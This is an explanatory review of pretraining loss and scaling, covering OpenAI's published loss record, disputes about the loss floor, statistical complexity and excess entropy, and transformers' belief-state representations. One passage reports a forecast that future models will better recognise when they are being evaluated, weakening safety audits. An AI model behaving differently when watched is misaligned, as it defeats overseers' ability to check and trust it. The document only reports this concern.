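Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, used artificial grammars to vary how often different patterns occur while keeping the structure of the text the same. When the task was to classify whole sequences, making some grammatical rules much rarer than others changed the exponent of the learning curve. In next-token prediction, it changed only the local details of the curve. This suggests that how fast loss falls depends more on distant context than on the rarity of patterns, at least in artificial languages without a long list of facts.

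Researchers could shuffle the sentences of a large collection of real text before training. This would remove most long-range correlations but keep word frequencies and any facts stated within a single sentence. If loss falls mainly because models learn to use more distant context, the loss curve should flatten early, once models can use context a full sentence long. If it falls mainly because models learn rare facts, shuffling should make less difference.

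Another approach is to look at which predictions improve as training data grows. The theory of usable distance implies that most gains come from longer contexts, while the theories based on rarity imply continuing gains on rare words even when the clue is right beside them. Wikipedia is a better place to look for gains on rare words than TinyStories, because simple children's stories contain few rare facts. The order of learning may also depend on the text. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) reports that transformers learn to use short contexts before long ones in some random grammars, but learn both together in sparser ones.

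To test whether skills are discrete, Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models of each size from different random starting points. If the loss on a token drops suddenly at about the same model size in every run, the drop is unlikely to be noise. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that found sudden improvements on particular groups of examples while the average loss fell smoothly.

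More than one explanation could be right, because the theory of usable distance covers training data but not model size. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, use Zipf's law to derive a power law for the size of a simple model, and their predictions closely match experiments on two collections of real text. The amount of data could therefore determine how much earlier text a model can use, while the number of parameters determines how many rare patterns it can store.

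## How close to the floor are the strongest models?

Most published scaling experiments use models far smaller than those behind today's chatbots, and developers rarely publish losses for their strongest models. On 22 November 2026, however, OpenAI published its record of losses going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures are for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compares this first stage of training (pretraining) to building a compressor, and argues that later methods mostly harness the intelligence it produces. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

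### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI tested all the models on the same snapshot of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The table gives the losses in nats per token and the capabilities Pachocki associates with them, as reported in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026).

| Loss | Perplexity | Model | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
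| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Recent models | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A recent model | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | New abilities, not yet known |

On this code, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. The range in the last row is close to one bit per token (0.693 nats), the uncertainty of a coin toss.

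OpenAI had tried its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year before the 0.76 model began to produce major results. Researchers watched on the company's Slack as a model solved one problem after another that they had thought about for years. It had no special training for any particular problem, according to 苏 (2026), in *OpenAI又想叫暂停*. DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026) cites as an example 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model wrote and OpenAI released on 6 October. One of them proves that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real parts of at most 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in the proof-checking language Lean, and the Lean community confirmed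 that the code compiles.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models at that level to be better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, which would make current safety audits less reliable. This forecast extends a pattern he noticed only in hindsight. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

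Loss also does not measure much of what makes recent models capable. Pachocki says that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly improves performance but does not lower perplexity. Models learn most of this skill after the stage at which OpenAI measures loss. For example, the reasoning model o3 does better on many benchmarks than GPT-4.5, which came out two months earlier, but has a worse loss (0.902, compared with 0.876). GPT-4o has about the same loss as o3, but its capability score is 127, while o3's is 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

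### The faster fall in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted OpenAI's losses against the models' release dates. They fitted two straight lines, leaving out an internal OpenAI model that appears on the chart, and estimated that the lines meet in February 2026. Loss falls by about 0.022 nats a year before this breakpoint and by about 0.156 after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

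The size of this jump depends on where the earlier period starts. The first line includes the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which took only a few months. According to DoNews, loss fell by 0.025 from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and then by 0.110 between February and November 2026. Those figures work out at 0.009 and 0.147 a year, a 16-fold increase.

During the slow period, GPT-4.5 had a slightly lower loss than GPT-5.2, which came out ten months later. Mowshowitz attributes this to GPT-4.5's larger size, so the flat stretch may partly reflect which sizes of model OpenAI chose to release. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the base model was finished.

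Pachocki attributes the faster fall in loss in 2026 mainly to long-running research and more computing power. AI contributed substantially to the design of the latest models, but he says automation accounts for only a small part of the acceleration so far. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as early as 2027.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more detailed explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so its research improvements accumulated without a large new model to apply them to. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which would leave time for another big training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three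 to four months. gw regards this as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. If it is right, part of the acceleration was OpenAI catching up, and the fall should slow once OpenAI has used the accumulated improvements.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic's curve makes it less likely that the decline is peculiar to OpenAI, but the two curves' levels can be compared only if both companies use the same test text and the same unit.

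If loss kept falling at 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. At the earlier rate of 0.022, this would take almost three years. The faster rate can't continue for long, because loss would reach zero in about five years, which is impossible when some of the choices that programmers make are arbitrary.

### Doubts about the measurement

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o in 2024. The newer tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so its tokens tend to be longer, which raises the loss per token. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change.

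If the new tokens are 5% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-5.2's loss of about 0.885 per new token would be 0.843 per old token, and the improvement since GPT-4 would be 0.067 instead of 0.025. The fall in 2026 would then be about 6 times as fast as the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, instead of 16 times. A missing correction could therefore make the speed-up look much larger than it was. But a switch of tokens in 2024 can't explain why loss fell by 0.11 in 2026.

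Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that the company's MAI-2 base model had a loss of 0.819 on the same test set. According to DoNews, Suleyman said that the results could be compared directly only because Microsoft and OpenAI use the same tokenizer, and that bits per byte might be better for future comparisons. Microsoft also had exceptional access to the test set, whereas most outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the code is private.

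The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, so a few unusual files could noticeably raise or lower the average. But all the models predict the same files, and a file full of arbitrary numbers is hard for all of them. The differences between models are therefore more reliable than the absolute levels, and the small test set casts less doubt on the break than on any estimate of the floor.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. One of Ord's arguments is that newer models have trained with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could have fallen faster than their loss on other text, and faster than their general ability improved. Raschka sees the chart as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, and expects that some future gains may come from working out how much code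 to include in the training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided comparing models by their loss on a fixed dataset for a similar reason. They trained small models using the public datasets and training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods had cut it by a factor of 3.7. If OpenAI's data has improved in a similar way, much of the fall in its models' loss could come from better training text. Some of that fall could reflect a real gain in ability, and some could come from training text that resembles OpenAI's code more closely.

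Ivanov partly answers Ord in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a study of 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Ivanov measured the losses of their base models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, using only material from after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly. The kind of text also made little difference when Ivanov used loss and release date to predict scores on a general index of capabilities.

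This makes it less likely that testing on code badly distorts the picture, but doesn't rule it out. The 19 models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Larger models usually predict every kind of text better, so the losses would correlate even if some developers had favoured code. A change in training data that lowered loss on code by a few hundredths of a nat could easily go unnoticed in such a comparison, and the whole fall in OpenAI's loss from February to November was only 0.11 nats. Ivanov is also unsure whether the findings apply to the strongest closed models. OpenAI could answer the objection more directly by publishing the same models' losses on recent prose.

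The relevant floor for OpenAI's chart is that of OpenAI's code, which is probably much lower than the floor for English because code is easier to predict than prose. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 is far below the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula, but that formula describes mostly prose, so this doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 went below the entropy of English.

### Why the distance to the floor is unknown

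Frederick Jelinek and three colleagues at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure how difficult a speech recognition task was, whereas OpenAI uses it to measure how good a model is. Perplexity depends on both the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model, and a single average can't separate the two. 杨 reports that Pachocki acknowledges the entropy of the data is unknown.

The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is 0.23 nats wherever the floor is, but its share of the reducible loss can vary widely with the floor. Both floors in this table are hypothetical.

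| Invented floor | Reducible loss at 0.99 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Share removed so far | Share of the remainder removed by reaching 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 33% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 59% | 44% |

If the floor is 0.3, two thirds of GPT-3.5's reducible loss would remain, and reaching a loss of 0.69 would be a modest further step. If the floor is 0.6, reaching 0.69 would require removing almost half of the remaining reducible loss.

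A breakdown of the remaining loss by type of token would help, but it would show only where the loss is, not how much of it a better model could remove. Code, for example, contains long predictable stretches, such as closing brackets and standard opening lines, along with new names, comments and numbers that a programmer could have chosen differently. Suppose that 80% of the tokens have an average surprisal of 0.1 nats and the other 20% an average of 3.4, for an overall loss of 0.76 nats per token. The floor would be at most 0.42 if an ideal predictor could halve the surprisal of the hard tokens, but at least 0.68 if those tokens were arbitrary choices that no predictor could guess any better.

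The floor also depends on how much code a model can read at once. A function's name may be hard to guess from one file but obvious to a reader who has seen the file that defines it. If OpenAI gave newer models longer stretches of code in the test, the floor would have fallen too, and part of the improvement would have come from the easier task.

The recorded losses put the floor for this test no higher than about 0.76, because a model's expected loss cannot be below the entropy. This assumes that the code was new to the model and that the small sample is not misleading. If so, the flat stretch around 0.9 between 2023 and 2025 was not the floor. Someone who fitted a constant to the chart in December 2025 might well have put the floor near 0.88, and the next year's models would have gone below it.

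A floor just under 0.76 is still possible. In a scaling law with a constant term, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, so if compute grows at a steady rate and nothing else changes, loss falls more and more slowly as it nears the floor. The fall sped up in 2026, so something must have changed, such as the growth rate of compute, the training methods or the choice of training data. A large enough change can speed up the fall even close to the floor.

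The floor affects how much extra compute, or equivalent improvement, OpenAI would have needed to lower the loss by 0.11. Suppose the loss fell from 0.87 to 0.76, and that the reducible loss, the part above the floor, is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15. OpenAI would then have needed about 4 times as much compute with a floor of 0.3, and about 33 times as much with a floor of 0.6. A higher floor would therefore make the 2026 improvement more impressive and harder to explain by extra compute alone.

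Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would be a useful start, but the exponent is uncertain as well as the floor. With a floor of 0.6 and an exponent of 0.3, about 6 times as much compute would be enough, not far from the 4 times needed with the lower floor and the smaller exponent. OpenAI's successive models differ in size, data and training method, so the plot could not easily separate the effects of these differences. Training models of different sizes on the same data with the same method would give a better, though still uncertain, estimate of the exponent.

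Even if the floor is just below 0.76, capabilities could keep improving. According to 苏, Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as it approaches the entropy of the data, but thinks that very small decreases could still bring new capabilities. This is at least arithmetically possible, because a model that learned a rule saving 5 nats on one token in a thousand would lower its average loss by only 0.005 nats, even if that token were the crucial step in a proof.

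## What does statistical complexity measure that entropy does not?

Statistical complexity, C_μ, is the average number of bits of memory that the best possible prediction requires, whereas entropy measures how much uncertainty an ideal predictor has left. Fair coin flips are as uncertain as possible, but predicting them requires no memory because earlier flips don't help. Predicting the last chapter of a detective novel may require remembering dozens of details from the first.

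The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced statistical complexity in 1989 as part of computational mechanics. "Computational" here refers to how a process stores and transforms information, not to computer simulation. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces the theory to methods for identifying chaotic dynamics in turbulent fluids. Peter Grassberger had proposed the same quantity in 1986 and called it true measure complexity.

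### Causal states and the ε-machine

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) puts two pasts in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for the whole future. A predictor doesn't need to record which of the two occurred. In the endless sequence 010101..., every past that ends in 0 is followed by 1010..., and every past that ends in 1 is followed by 0101..., so there are two causal states.

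The definition refers to the whole future because a detail may become useful only later. For example, a source might produce two random digits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then start again. The first digit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor must remember it to predict the third.

The ε-machine of a source consists of its causal states and the transitions between them. For each state, it gives the probability of every possible next symbol. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, so a predictor that has the current state can update it after each symbol without rereading earlier ones.

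Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no predictor can do as well as the causal states with less memory. Suppose a predictor sorts pasts into memory states. If one of these contains pasts from two causal states, the predictor has to blend their different probabilities. A blend is more uncertain than its parts are on average, so the predictor does worse than it would with the full past. To do equally well, it has to use the causal states or split them further, and splitting them takes more memory. The causal states are therefore the only states that predict this well with the least memory, except that pasts with probability zero can be sorted in any way.

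Write p(s) for the share of time that the source spends in causal state s. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the states:

C_μ = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A source with a single causal state has a C_μ of 0, and one with eight equally common states has a C_μ of 3 bits.

### The area above the floor

A related measure comes directly from the context curve, the graph of conditional entropy H_n against the number of symbols n that the predictor has seen. The excess entropy is the total height of the curve above its limit:

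excess entropy = (H_0 − H_∞) + (H_1 − H_∞) + (H_2 − H_∞) + ...

The excess entropy is the area between the curve and its floor. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, describe it in terms of amnesia. If a perfect predictor forgets everything it has read and has to start again, the excess entropy is the total extra surprisal it can expect before it fully recovers.

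A language model tested on separate windows of text starts each window without the earlier context, which raises its average loss. For an ideal predictor, the average loss over a window of N tokens exceeds the entropy rate, H_∞, by the excess entropy accumulated over those tokens divided by N. If the total excess entropy is finite, a window ten times as long eventually makes this gap about ten times as small.

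Excess entropy also equals the information that the entire past contains about the entire future, which is one of several equivalent definitions in *Infinite Excess Entropy Processes with Countable-State Generators* (2011). The causal state contains all of that information, because once the state is known, the rest of the past adds nothing. C_μ measures all the information in the state, so it is never smaller than the excess entropy. The two are equal only if knowing the whole future would be enough to work out the present state.

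### Four sources worked by hand

A fair coin has one causal state, since past flips don't change the probabilities of future ones. Its entropy rate is 1 bit per flip, and both its C_μ and its excess entropy are 0. A sequence that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 has an entropy rate of 0, but a predictor must remember which digit came last. The two digits are equally common, so C_μ is 1 bit. The excess entropy is also 1 bit, because H_0 is 1 and every later H_n is 0.

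In the Golden Mean process, the source from the first section, a 0 is followed by either digit with equal probability, and a 1 is always followed by a 0. The process gets its name because each added digit multiplies the number of possible sequences by a factor that approaches the golden ratio. Its two causal states are "the last digit was 0", which holds two thirds of the time, and "the last digit was 1".

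C_μ = ⅔ × log₂ 1.5 + ⅓ × log₂ 3 = 0.918 bits

The entropy rate is 0.667 bits per digit, as in the first section.

In the Even process, 1s occur only in blocks of even length. The source repeatedly emits either a single 0 or a pair of 1s, chosen at random. A predictor must track whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. If it is even, either digit is equally likely, and if it is odd, the next digit must be 1. The even state also holds two thirds of the time, so the entropy rate and C_μ are the same as for the Golden Mean process. The two ε-machines differ only in the label on the forced step back to the first state, which is 0 in the Golden Mean process and 1 in the Even process.

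The context curves, however, are very different:

| Digits of context | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Mean, bits per digit | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Even, bits per digit | 0.918 | 0.874 | 0.792 | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.667 |

One digit of context is enough for the Golden Mean process, so only the first column adds to the excess entropy, which is 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.252 bits. For the Even process, one digit is often not enough. After a 0 (a third of the time), the predictor knows that the count is even and has 1 bit of uncertainty. After a single visible 1, the count is equally likely to be even or odd, so the chance of another 1 is ¾ and the uncertainty is 0.811 bits. The average is 0.874. A longer context is more likely to include a 0 from which to start counting, and the gap above the floor halves with every two further digits.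 The first two gaps are 0.252 and 0.208, so the total is (0.252 + 0.208) × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), or 0.918 bits. (Crutchfield and Feldman's table has 0.902, a numerical estimate.)

The two excess entropies differ because the future always reveals the present state in the Even process, but not always in the Golden Mean process. In the Even process, someone who saw only the future could count the 1s before the next 0 and tell whether the present count is even or odd, so the excess entropy equals C_μ. In the Golden Mean process, if the next digit is 0, as it is two thirds of the time, the last digit is equally likely to have been 0 or 1, and later digits don't help determine which. The missing information averages 0.667 bits, which is the gap between C_μ and the excess entropy. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) calls such processes cryptic because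 much of their state information is hidden from an observer.

### The same floor over different structures

A biased coin that lands heads 17.4% of the time also has an entropy rate of 0.667 bits. So does the three-digit source described earlier, which has five causal states: one at the start of each cycle, two after the first digit, and two after the second. Crutchfield and Feldman give its excess entropy as 2 bits, but direct calculation gives 2.25. The position in the cycle accounts for 1.58 of these bits, and the remaining 0.67 are the average information about earlier digits that the predictor still needs.

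| Source | Entropy rate | C_μ | Excess entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Biased coin (17.4% heads) | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Golden Mean | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| Even | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Two random digits, then a comparison | 0.667 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Someone who knew only the lowest attainable loss could not tell the last four apart. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) gives a geometric reason. When the excess entropy is finite, the entropy of a long block of n symbols is close to nH_∞ plus the excess entropy. Plotted against n, this is a straight line with the entropy rate H_∞ as its slope and the excess entropy as its intercept, so the entropy rate does not determine the excess entropy.

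C_μ and excess entropy also miss some structural differences between sequences. The repeating sequences 11000..., 10101... and 10000... all have period 5. Each has an entropy rate of 0, and a C_μ and excess entropy of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, because predicting it requires only the position in the cycle. Crutchfield and Feldman distinguish them with another sum, which gives more weight to gaps that persist at longer contexts. The full ε-machine also distinguishes them, but a single number derived from it may not.

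### Why the total is probably infinite for language

In all these examples, the context curve reaches its floor at once or approaches it exponentially. Language seems to approach its floor much more slowly, roughly as n^−γ. Cagnetta and colleagues' estimates of γ are close to 0.3.

If the gap above the floor is A/n^γ, its sum up to N tokens is about A × N^(1−γ)/(1−γ). With γ at 0.3, the sum grows as N^0.7 without limit, so the excess entropy is infinite. C_μ can't be smaller than the excess entropy, so it is infinite too. Crutchfield and Feldman show that 1/n is the dividing line, and that the sum is infinite if the gap shrinks at that rate or more slowly. They also review older studies of texts such as the Bible, *Moby Dick* and a software manual, which found exponents between 0.4 and 0.6. With these exponents, the sum would grow more slowly, as N^0.4 to N^0.6, but still without limit.

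One can still compare how fast the totals grow. If excess entropy grows as N^0.7, where N is the length of the text, then ten times as much text has about five times as much excess entropy. An ideal predictor's average loss over a window would then approach the entropy rate slowly, with the gap halving each time the window becomes ten times as long.

To predict as well as one that can still see the whole text so far, a predictor that has read N tokens must retain at least the information those tokens give about the future. If that information grows as N^0.7, the minimum memory rises about fivefold for every tenfold increase in text. A predictor with a fixed amount of memory would eventually fall short, even if it kept the most useful information.

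### Growth as a measure of complexity

In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby classify sources by this growth rate. They use the term "predictive information" for the information that N symbols give about the future. It equals the sum of the gaps above the floor up to N, so each gap is the amount that one more symbol adds. As N increases, predictive information stays finite for some sources, grows as the logarithm of N for others, and grows as a power of N for the rest.

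They illustrate this with three simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down like a 1 or a 0. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influence each other with a fixed strength. In the second, the strength changes at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, the strength changes just as often, but spins also influence distant ones. The total entropies of all three chains look like straight lines when plotted against block length. When they subtracted the part proportional to length, the remainder stayed constant for the first chain, grew logarithmically with length for the second and grew as a power of length for the third.

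In the first chain, only the last spin helps to predict the next. In the second, there is also one unknown number to estimate, the current strength of the interaction. The error of the estimate shrinks as 1/√N, so doubling the data adds half a bit of precision. With K unknown numbers, the predictive information grows as

(K/2) × log₂ N

For a coin with an unknown bias, K is 1, and the formula gives about 5 bits after 1,000 flips and 10 bits after a million. In the third chain, more data reveal weaker and more distant influences, so the number of things worth learning keeps growing. The same happens when estimating a smooth curve in increasing detail. Bialek and colleagues calculated that predictive information grows as √N in one such case. They saw hints that language belongs in this class, and an exponent of 0.7 would put it there.

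They also argue that the growing part of the predictive information is the only measure of complexity that meets certain reasonable conditions. They begin with Shannon's conditions for a measure of uncertainty, which only entropy satisfies. They then require that the measure not depend on the coordinates used to record a continuous signal, which excludes the part of the entropy proportional to length. This second condition matters little for text, which already consists of discrete symbols. A simpler reason to exclude that part is that coin flips would otherwise count as highly complex.

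Fast growth means that there is a lot to remember, but the rule behind it may still be simple. The Thue–Morse sequence, for example, comes from starting with a 1 and repeatedly replacing every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10. Crutchfield and Feldman report that its conditional entropy falls to zero as 1/n, so its excess entropy is infinite, though a few lines of code can generate it. (Epiplexity, a newer measure, takes the predictor's limited computing power into account.)

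### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The claim that excess entropy is infinite concerns a limit that no one can measure. The estimates of γ cover at most a few tens of tokens, too few to show how a sum behaves over a million tokens. The table compares three made-up context curves, and the second and third also appeared in the section on context length. Between 10 and 50 characters of context, all three stay within 0.02 bits of each other.

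| H_n in bits per character | Floor | Excess entropy up to 10,000 characters | Up to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 + 53/(n + 14)^1.5 | 0.68 | 28 bits | 29 bits |
| 0.5 + 2/√n | 0.5 | 400 bits | 4,000 bits |
| 1.92/n^0.23 | 0 | 3,000 bits | 104,000 bits |

The first curve has a finite excess entropy of 29 bits. By a million characters, the totals for the other two are about 140 and 3,600 times as large. Much of the difference comes from the floor, H_∞, because an error in it changes both the size of the sum and how fast it grows.

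Longer measurements make the first curve unlikely. It is almost flat by 1,000 characters, but the losses Scheibner and colleagues measured on web pages were still falling at nearly 10,000. Even if part of that fall comes from shrinking model error, a finite total as small as 29 bits looks implausible. The total could still be finite but very large, because the curve could level off after 100,000 characters or at the length of a book.

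One can measure the growth without knowing the floor by comparing the total surprisal of the second half of a passage with and without the first half as context. For an ideal predictor, the average reduction in surprisal is the information that the first half gives about the second, and H_∞ cancels out. Repeating this for increasingly long passages would show how fast the information grows over the lengths tested. With a real model, the result is only an estimate, because the model's errors in the two conditions may not cancel. A model that uses long contexts poorly would make the growth look slower than it is.

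### Distinctions that barely matter

C_μ weights each causal state by how often it occurs, regardless of how much it improves prediction. Two pasts belong to different states if the probabilities of what follows them differ at all, even in the tenth decimal place.

Crutchfield and Feldman describe a "simple nondeterministic source" with only three internal states, which an observer can't see directly. The best prediction depends on the number of 0s since the last 1. Immediately after a 1, the next digit is always 0. After one 0, the chance of a 1 is 1/4, and after two, three and four 0s it is 1/3, 3/8 and 2/5. The chance keeps rising towards 1/2 but never reaches it. Each count therefore gives a different prediction and is a separate causal state, so there are infinitely many causal states. The statistical complexity, C_μ, is still finite, at 2.71 bits, because high counts are rare. The excess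 entropy is only 0.147 bits.

A predictor could also stop counting early and treat all higher counts alike:

| What the predictor remembers | Memory (bits) | Loss (bits per digit) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.8113 |
| Whether the last digit was a 1 | 0.81 | 0.6887 |
| The count of 0s, up to 2 | 1.50 | 0.6800 |
| The count of 0s, up to 3 | 1.98 | 0.6784 |
| The exact count | 2.71 | 0.6779 |

The first 0.81 bits of memory remove 92% of the reducible loss. The last 0.73 bits lower the loss by less than 0.001 bits per digit. C_μ corresponds only to the bottom row, although the predictor in the second or third row is better for most purposes.

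Shalizi and Crutchfield described this trade-off as a "prediction frontier", made up of the simplest possible predictor at each level of accuracy, from one with no memory to the full ε-machine. They left its shape as an open question. For language, the frontier is probably more informative than C_μ. If C_μ is infinite, no real predictor can reach the full ε-machine, and the practical question is how much each additional bit of memory lowers the loss.

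### Estimating C_μ from data

The theorems about causal states assume that the exact probabilities of sequences of every length are known and that the source's statistics never change. Neither assumption holds for text. Shalizi and Crutchfield expected existing methods for reconstructing an ε-machine to find the right one given unlimited data and computing time, but they noted that there was still no theory of the errors these methods make on limited data.

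An estimate of C_μ from a finite sample can be too high or too low. Suppose someone who doesn't know a coin is fair compares 100 flips that follow heads with 100 that follow tails, and gets 47% heads in the first group and 55% in the second. Treating any difference as real would give two causal states where there is only one. To avoid this, researchers have to ignore small differences, but then they may merge states that are distinct, and the estimate depends on the tolerance they choose.

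Telling similar states apart can take a lot of data. In the simple nondeterministic source, the chance of a 1 is 45.5% after ten 0s and 45.8% after eleven. Such long runs are rare, so the difference would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 70 million digits. A predictor that used one probability for both cases would lose only about 0.00000004 bits per digit.

C_μ is even harder to estimate for text, because almost every long passage occurs only once and researchers have to use a language model's probabilities instead of counts. If the model gives slightly different probabilities after two equivalent pasts, a strict test will put them in different states, and C_μ will partly reflect the model's errors. Excess entropy is easier to estimate because it needs only average losses at different context lengths, but those averages don't show what a predictor has to remember.

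## Do trained networks track the hidden states that this theory describes?

Statistical complexity is hard to estimate from text, but researchers can look inside trained networks for the information it measures. They train a network on an artificial source whose hidden states they know, then check whether the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a token, contain what an ideal predictor would remember. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem implies that this information must be in the memory of any network that reads one token at a time, carries forward only a fixed memory and predicts as well as possible. A transformer can look back over the whole context, so it could in principle work out each prediction from scratch, and only experiments can show whether it tracks hidden states.

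### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a source that moves between states an observer can't see and emits a token with each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. In state S₀ the next digit is 0, in S₁ it is 1, and in S_R it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

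A reader who knows these rules but starts at an unknown point can only assign a probability to each state. This set of probabilities is the reader's belief state. At the start, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is a 1:

| State before the digit | Belief | Chance of a 1 | Product | State after the digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₀ | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | S₁ |
| S₁ | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | S_R |
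| S_R | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | S₀ |

The products add up to 1/2, the probability of seeing a 1. Dividing each product by this total gives the new belief: 2/3 for S_R and 1/3 for S₀. If the second digit is also a 1, the source can't have been in S₀, so it must have been in S_R and is now in S₀. The reader knows its state from then on.

In general, let η be the list of current probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ the table of chances of emitting token x while moving from one state to another. The new belief is

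η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (the sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

A belief determines the probabilities of the whole future, so two pasts that lead to the same belief belong to the same causal state. A few hidden states can lead to infinitely many beliefs, as in the simple nondeterministic source, so predicting a source can take far more memory than running it.

Different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token. After "01", the source in the example is certainly in S_R. After "10", it is equally likely to be in S₀ or S₁. In both cases the next digit has an even chance of being 0. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, and has a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that stored only its forecast for the next digit would do worse one step later.

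### Finding beliefs in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. They calculated the correct belief for every possible input, then used linear regression to map the 64 activations at the last layer to the three probabilities in that belief. Because the probabilities add up to 1, each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The correct beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal, because each further token maps the whole pattern into smaller copies of itself. The beliefs recovered from the activations formed nearly the same fractal.

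A regression with 64 inputs might produce a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several checks. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, becoming more accurate as the loss fell.

The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for Mess3, a linear formula converts the next-token probabilities into the belief and back. A network that stored only those probabilities would therefore show the same fractal.

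A second source, described in the previous section, avoids this problem. It emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. A reader can hold any of 36 beliefs about it, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the network's versions of these beliefs were. The distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in those distances (R² = 0.95), while the distances between next-digit forecasts accounted for only 31%. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later digits.

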